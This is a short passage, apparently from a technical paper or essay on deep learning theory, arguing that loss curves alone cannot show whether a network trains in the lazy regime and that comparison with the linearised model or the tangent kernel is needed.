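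A lazy network trained with small steps would also satisfy the conditions, up to a small error, so a loss curve is not enough to tell whether a network is lazy. That requires comparing the network with its linearised model or tracking its tangent kernel, as Vyas and colleagues did for small convolutional networks. The language models in this section start from random weights, so they have to learn their features during the same runs whose loss curves look convex.
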